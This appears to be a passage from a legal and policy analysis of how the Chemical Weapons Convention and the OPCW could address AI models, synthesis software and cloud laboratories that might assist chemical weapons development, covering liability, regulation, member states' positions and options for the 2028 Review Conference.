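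Someone also has to be doing something the Convention prohibits. A molecule that exists only in a computer file is not a toxic chemical, so it cannot be a chemical weapon under Article II. But the Convention forbids developing chemical weapons, and it does not define "develop". Someone who uses software to choose a poison they intend to make may already be developing a weapon, while someone who runs the same search out of curiosity is not. The software's records would look identical in both cases.

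The hardest question is what the helper must know, which Article I does not specify. When one state helps another break the law, the Commission requires the helper to know the circumstances, and its commentary adds that the helper must mean to make the wrongful act easier. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice similarly held in 2007 that a state is complicit only if it at least knows what the killers intend. The court did not find Serbia complicit, but it held that Serbia had failed in a separate duty to prevent genocide, which arises once a state should have known of a serious risk.

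Those rules concern other wrongs, but lawyers would probably reason from them. The table applies a test of knowledge to four invented cases.

| Case | Would the state be assisting? |
|---|---|
| A private company sells a chatbot, and a stranger uses it to plan a poisoning | No. The sale is not the state's act, and nobody in government knew |
| A state laboratory publishes a toxicity model, and a stranger misuses it | Probably not. The act is the state's, but it did not know of the plan |
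| The laboratory keeps serving one user after police warn that he is making a weapon | Probably |
| A ministry gives an armed group a model adapted for making a weapon | Yes |

Article I mentions no mental element, so someone could read it more strictly and argue that a state assists whenever its software in fact helps. But by the same argument, supplying a chemistry textbook or laboratory glassware would be unlawful assistance. The argument would also conflict with Article XI, under which states undertake to exchange scientific information about peaceful chemistry as fully as possible.

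Dangerous-capability evaluations complicate this a little. A textbook author has only a vague idea that a reader might misuse the book, whereas a developer that has tested its model may have evidence that it helps beginners. Anthropic, for example, treats its recent models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. On the usual reading, knowing what a model can do, without knowing anything about a particular user, would not make the developer an accomplice, though a legislature could still make releasing such a model without safeguards a separate offence.

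### What a government may require of developers

Article VII requires each member state to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the Convention prohibits states from doing. That includes assisting, so national offences usually cover those who help as well as those who make the weapons. In the United States, section 229 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly makes, holds or uses a chemical weapon, or who assists or induces someone else to do so. A developer could be prosecuted if it kept serving a customer it knew was making a nerve agent, but not if the customer had deceived it.

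Courts may also read such laws narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's section 229 conviction for spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's door, car and letterbox. It held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover an ordinary local assault. Courts would probably also require clearer wording before letting a prosecutor apply the word "assist" to the release of a general-purpose chatbot.

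Parliaments are free to go beyond the Convention's minimum by requiring tests before release, identity checks for synthesis software, or records that investigators can obtain with a warrant. Article VI gives such laws some support because it requires states to adopt the measures necessary to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes. Governments could disagree about whether those measures now include controls on software or whether controls on the chemicals are enough, and the text does not settle the question.

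The duty to investigate may prove more useful. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias reminded members, while speaking about Ukraine, that national measures under Article VII include the capacity to investigate alleged use of chemicals as weapons. If some of the evidence is in a chatbot company's logs, police with no legal way to obtain them will have trouble investigating properly.

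Article XI limits the rules that members could impose on AI developers. Members may not keep restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the Convention and impede trade or scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes. A rule that stopped companies from selling synthesis software to whole groups of developing countries would probably raise this issue, though a filter that blocks requests about nerve agents is unlikely to. Iran and others have complained for years that the Australia Group's export controls, which cover equipment and some related software as well as chemicals, are restrictions of this kind.

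Software is also hard to control under the Australia Group's rules, which do not apply to technology in the public domain. A company that sold a specialised program to selected customers might need a licence to export it. But if a developer posted a model for anyone to download, the exemption would probably cover it, and authorities could not recall the copies already downloaded.

Lawmakers who have regulated frontier AI so far have not built on the Convention. California's law on frontier models covers help with chemical weapons as one source of catastrophic risk, which it defines as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage. A developer could fully comply without considering the poisoning of one person, which also violates the Convention. Few countries have companies that build frontier models, so whether the treaty's wider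 ban influences how companies build them depends mainly on the United States and China.

### Why a model does not fit the Schedules

The Schedules list chemicals, most of them by structure, so a company can tell from a compound's structure whether it is listed. States then declare how much a plant makes or uses. AI models have no equivalent of either the structure or the quantity. A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer can store in a file and copy in minutes, so the same model can be in many places at once.

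Article II's definition of a production facility does little to bring AI developers under the Convention. It covers equipment for the stage of production where the flow of materials would contain a Schedule 1 chemical, or certain other chemicals that could serve as weapons. Software that suggests a method and the data centre that runs it handle no materials. The definition could cover a robot that carried out that stage, whether a person or an AI system wrote its instructions.

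Deciding which models to list would be harder still. European law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. But a small specialised program may matter more for chemistry than a large general one. The drug-discovery model that proposed 40,000 potentially toxic substances in 2022 was far below that threshold. A model's abilities also change after release, when users retrain it on new data or connect it to other tools, as the builders of *ChemCrow* did with GPT-4, so a government's declaration could be out of date within a month.

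Inspectors depend on objects that leave traces. In January 2026 a Secretariat team went to a military base near Aleppo in Syria to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, and found that someone had removed them a month earlier. The next day Syrian officials said the cylinders had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, where the team then saw parts that may have come from them. If an official deleted an AI model, or said he had, there might be no physical remains to inspect, and inspectors could not prove that nobody had kept a copy.

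Cloud laboratories would fit the Convention much better than AI developers, because they have buildings, equipment and stocks of chemicals. However, the rules on unscheduled organic chemicals apply only to plant sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or more than 30 tonnes for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. A laboratory that makes a few grams for each customer would fall far below those limits. States could lower the limits or write a separate rule for remotely operated laboratories, so that the Convention's rules cover the stage where chemicals are made.

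Adding AI models to the treaty itself would require an amendment. A third of the members, or 65 states, would have to support holding an Amendment Conference. A majority of all members, at least 97, would then have to vote for the change with no state voting against it, and every state that voted for it would have to ratify it. States Parties used a simpler procedure, meant for technical changes to the annexes, to add the Novichok agents to Schedule 1, but regulating software companies would be very difficult to present as a technical change.

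### The question of a mandate

The working group concluded that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but could contribute to certification standards and take part in international talks on AI, especially those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The group was almost certainly right about governing. Article VIII lets the Conference discuss any matter within the Convention's scope, which plainly includes new ways of making chemical weapons, but it gives no organ power over private companies. The Secretariat is also unlikely to claim authority over software, since it has been careful about its authority on matters much closer to its traditional work. Arias told the Council in March 2026 that the Conference had tasked his staff with identifying the perpetrators of chemical attacks only in Syria, and that doing so elsewhere would require members to decide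 case by case. He said the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative" on the alleged attacks in Sudan.

Advising is easier to justify, because no rule prevents staff from writing to a company that sells synthesis software, explaining the Convention and asking what checks it makes. In its OPCW report, the working group also wanted contact with cloud laboratories to encourage them to examine their customers, learn the relevant control lists and set up ways to spot suspicious requests. It admitted that the OPCW's traditional outreach no longer reached everyone who mattered. The OPCW has long worked with chemists' societies and universities, but a software company may employ few people from either.

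Certification falls between advice and regulation. Unlike a place on the group's proposed list of vendors, a certificate is an endorsement, so the OPCW would share the blame if a certified product later helped someone make a poison. It would be safer for the OPCW to help write the standard and let another body award the certificate.

The OPCW has relevant experience from its proficiency tests. Laboratories that want to analyse its samples must first do well in these tests, in which they identify chemicals in samples whose contents the organisers know. A similar test for synthesis software could mix requests for listed chemicals with requests for harmless compounds that look like them, and count how many of each the software's filter blocked. Vendors could run the test without learning anything new about weapons, as long as the OPCW took every dangerous example from the public Schedules. The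 OPCW would learn little from it about how well filters catch unlisted poisons, because catching those requires a filter that can judge toxicity.

### Proposals to go further

Scholars have suggested more than the working group adopted. The scientists behind the 2022 drug-discovery experiment proposed a hotline for developers to report suspicious work to the authorities. They also suggested offering sensitive models through an online service, so that the owner can control access, and writing a code of conduct for AI modelled on The Hague Ethical Guidelines. Chemists wrote those guidelines, a set of principles for responsible chemistry, with the OPCW's support in 2015. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's paper on cloud laboratories focused on export controls and on checks that the laboratories could make themselves.

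Most of these ideas would leave the decisions with companies or national governments, but members of the Convention could also act internationally. They could agree to interpret Article VII as meaning that their criminal laws should cover anyone who knowingly supplies software or remote laboratory work for a chemical weapon. The Secretariat could receive reports of suspicious requests that cross borders and pass them to the right National Authority. Chemists from the Designated Laboratories could help developers design harmless tests.

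The first objection to a larger role is that the Convention's institutions move slowly. The Board mentioned AI in its advice to the 2018 Review Conference, but a working group on it started only in 2025. Even when members moved quickly, after the Novichok attack in England in March 2018, the change to the Schedules took effect only in June 2020. Developers can release several generations of frontier models in that time. This is a good argument against asking 193 governments to decide which models are dangerous. Speed matters less for a legal principle, which would not need revising with every release.

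The lack of consensus is also less of a barrier than it looks, because the Conference can vote. In June 2018 it voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify attackers in Syria, against the opposition of Russia, Iran and others. In 2021 it voted that police may not lawfully use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The 2021 decision is the closer precedent for AI because it interpreted the existing text without adding a new duty. However, states that lose a vote may not cooperate afterwards, and a rule on software would depend heavily on the cooperation of the few countries that produce it.

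The Convention is a treaty between governments, but the OPCW already inspects private companies under it. In 2025 its inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to Arias, and many of those plants belong to private firms. Chemical companies accepted inspections partly because they had helped negotiate the Convention and preferred one set of rules. AI developers had no part in those negotiations. Inspectors also know what an illicit reactor looks like, but they have no comparable way to recognise a dangerous AI model.

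Secrecy is a more serious objection. A developer's chemistry tests may describe exactly where beginners fail, and a company would hesitate to send them to an organisation of 193 member states, some of which accuse others of using chemical weapons. The OPCW has strict confidentiality rules, but it is also a target for cyberattacks. Arias reported that its systems had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in about five months, and that staff had stopped an advanced malware campaign. Developers could reduce the risk by sharing methods and overall scores but withholding the questions and answers.

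Other bodies are already working on AI, so the OPCW might only duplicate their work. The EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American government all have more staff who understand frontier models than the OPCW does, but they are less likely to know what chemical weapons programmes have found difficult. They also do not represent most of the OPCW's members, many of which have no AI institute and would learn about the risk through their National Authorities or not at all. Dividing the work would avoid much of the duplication, provided these bodies wanted the OPCW's help.

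### What members have said

Britain has said the most about AI and the Convention's future. It told the Conference in November 2026 that AI offered opportunities for verification but "could also change the nature and prevalence of the threat", according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. It wanted the OPCW to anticipate these changes and asked members to make sure before 2028 that the Secretariat's expertise and tools were adequate. These requests all concern the OPCW's own abilities, and Britain did not mention AI companies or offer the services of its AI Security Institute.

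China has stressed access to AI. The theme of its Shanghai workshop, "AI for Good and for All", comes from the title of an action plan on AI training for developing countries that it presented to the United Nations in 2024. The working group cited the plan, and a General Assembly resolution on the same subject that China had sponsored, when looking for models for its own training proposals. The working group also held its second meeting at a Shanghai centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS, emerging economies including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. China has therefore influenced how the OPCW talks about sharing AI, and in Shanghai it offered its own regulations as an example to study, but neither amounts to a call for treaty rules on developers.

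South Korea would be a natural country to connect the OPCW's discussions of AI with the discussions at AI safety summits. It has spoken at the OPCW of AI's "dual nature", and in 2024 it hosted the second AI safety summit, where companies made commitments about testing frontier models.

The United States helped pay for the working group, and a Pentagon official warned in London in October 2026 that AI was making chemical weapons easier to acquire. But unpaid US contributions have left the OPCW short of the money it would need to act on such warnings. At the United Nations in September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectorate of its own. He did not mention the OPCW.

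Russia's dealings with the Secretariat have centred on matters other than AI. In March 2026 Arias mentioned Russian notes about the Salisbury poisoning and the death of Alexei Navalny, and a Russian request for a technical visit, but nothing from Moscow on AI. A Russian diplomat spoke on the Rabat conference's panel about AI's challenges to the Convention. The dispute over Ukraine probably matters more than his remarks, since Russia has little reason to support new powers for an organisation whose members refused it a seat on the Executive Council in November 2026.

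Developing countries have mostly asked for training and technology. Morocco wanted more resources for the Board and a fairer share of the benefits of AI. In Shanghai, participants from developing countries asked for wider access. The working group found that some members had inadequate rules for protecting sensitive data, or none. Its proposed programme would prioritise data management and training officials to recognise misuse. Interest is wide. More than 200 delegates from 141 countries came to the annual meeting of National Authorities in November 2025, where emerging technologies including AI were a priority.

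In November 2026, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Gharibabadi, called for a return to "a culture of consensus" at the OPCW, according to Mehr News' *Chemical arms are unjustifiable under any circumstances*. He was not talking about AI, but a government that objects to sanctions and to decisions by vote would probably scrutinize any proposal that let technologically advanced states restrict chemistry software.

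As a group, members want the OPCW to understand AI, use it and teach others about it. The governments best placed to regulate frontier developers have not asked the OPCW to help them do so.

### What followed the March 2026 report

Arias introduced the working group's report, which made 16 recommendations, to the Executive Council on 10 March 2026. It was already on the OPCW's website, but the Board still had to adopt it formally and Arias then had to endorse it. He called it "a relevant document" and hoped it would be a basis for discussion, but did not say which recommendations he favoured.

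He also reported that in 2025 the Secretariat introduced a platform that uses AI to search scientific publications, patents and news for technologies the OPCW might want to test. The platform is similar to the monitoring the group later recommended, but it was meant to find equipment for inspectors, not signs of misuse.

A workshop in Seoul followed in June 2026. Like the meetings in Rabat and Shanghai, it could inform governments, but only the Council and the Conference can commit members or money.

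Sabrina Dallafior took over as Director-General the next month. On her first day she stressed the norm against chemical weapons and compliance with the Convention, according to the British statement to the Council in October. The organisers of that month's London conference on destroying chemical weapons quoted her on Syria, where she saw "successful multilateralism in action". In public she has emphasised compliance and Syria more than AI.

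The Conference of the States Parties met from 23 to 27 November. TASS listed its main business as the 2027 budget, elections to the Council, the report on how members had implemented the Convention in 2025, and cooperation in peaceful chemistry. It did not list AI as a separate item. In its speech to the Conference, Britain praised two recent Council decisions, one on the revised budget and one on analysing biotoxins (poisons produced by living things), but mentioned no decision on AI. Both accounts date from early in the week, so delegates may have adopted something on AI later, but the accounts suggest that no major proposal was under consideration.

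The biotoxin decision suggests how long such work takes. Another of the Board's working groups recommended an informal network of laboratories for analysing biotoxins in April 2023. The Secretariat's draft decision to set up a network reached the Council three and a half years later, in October 2026. At the same pace, a decision based on the AI report would come in autumn 2029, after the next Review Conference. Some advice has moved faster. A working group on education reported in November 2014, and the Conference created a permanent advisory board on the subject about a year later. In both cases members had something definite to approve, a network or a board. Most of the AI recommendations are for the Secretariat to monitor, explore or engage, which gives the Council little to vote on.

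### Syria, Ukraine and the budget

Arias's March statement shows what AI was competing with. He gave Syria six of its 34 numbered paragraphs and the AI report one.

Syria was then the OPCW's most demanding case. Only 7 of 26 outstanding problems with the former government's declarations had been resolved. More than 100 places may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, and the Secretariat had visited 20 since March 2025. Seven staff were stuck in Damascus until it was safe to travel. The new Syrian government's cooperation increased the work, because inspectors could now visit sites and read files that its predecessor had kept from them. In July 2026 members restored Syria's voting rights, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions.

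Syria might also be the best place to try the working group's ideas. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes with more than 50,000 pages of documents, which the Secretariat scanned and its experts began to analyse. Software that turns scanned pages into searchable text, with people checking the results, is very close to what the group proposed for declarations. Arias did not say whether the experts were using AI. If they were, and it found records they would have missed, that would give members a better reason to pay for such tools than any general report could.

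The war in Ukraine takes up political attention more than staff time. The Secretariat had made three technical visits by March 2026 and found a riot control agent in battlefield samples. In November Ukraine published its own investigation, which concluded that Russia was using such agents as weapons, and Britain called for the OPCW to independently identify those responsible. That would need a decision by members, which would be among the most divisive they could take. Ambassadors gathering votes on Ukraine are unlikely to spend much effort on cloud laboratories.

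The OPCW's funding limits everything else it can do. It carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Arias warned in March that travel costs and security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme, and in December unpaid contributions forced a pause. Britain welcomed the revised 2027 budget because it provided for the 241 inspections and work in Syria. If members are fighting to keep the inspections they already have, they will see hiring data scientists as something that can wait.

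Voluntary contributions could pay for AI work, as they did for the working group. Britain announced several in November, including £350,000 for Syria, about £100,000 for an emergency exercise in Africa, and £230,000 for chemical safety and security, laboratories and technical expertise. It earmarked none of this for AI, although part of the £230,000 could support AI work.

### What the 2028 Review Conference could decide

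Britain wants the Sixth Review Conference to produce "substantial reform" of verification. The conference cannot amend the treaty, but it can agree on how members should interpret the treaty and can instruct the Secretariat.

The easiest decision would be to confirm that the ban covers any toxic chemical made for a forbidden purpose, whether a person or a program designed it. Arias has already given the reasoning. When five European governments concluded in February 2026 that a toxin originally found in frogs had killed Navalny, he replied that neither a poison's origin nor its method of production matters under Article II. Confirming the same for AI would not change the law, but it would remove the excuse that a program designed the chemical and give developers a clear sentence to quote in their own rules.

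Members could also ask each government to check whether its criminal law covers people who knowingly supply software or remote laboratory work for a chemical weapon. The OPCW already helps states draft their laws, so this would need little new money. These checks would not settle what to do about companies that are careless but unaware of any crime. Governments that want testing before release would still have to require it themselves.

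A decision on cloud laboratories would be more ambitious. The Conference could ask members to report, voluntarily at first, which remotely operated chemical laboratories they have and how those laboratories check customers. The OPCW would get information that the working group found missing from public sources, and governments would learn which of their agencies, if any, was responsible for these laboratories. States with large laboratory industries might resist even voluntary reporting, fearing that it would become mandatory.

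The form of the decision may matter as much as its content. The last two Review Conferences, in 2018 and 2023, ended without an agreed final document because members were divided over chemical attacks and who was to blame for them. If AI appears only in a few paragraphs of the next final document, a dispute over Ukraine could block that document too. Members could instead vote on a separate AI decision by itself. Its sponsors would have to start drafting well before 2028, and they would have a better chance if they included both countries that build AI models and countries that mainly want access to them.
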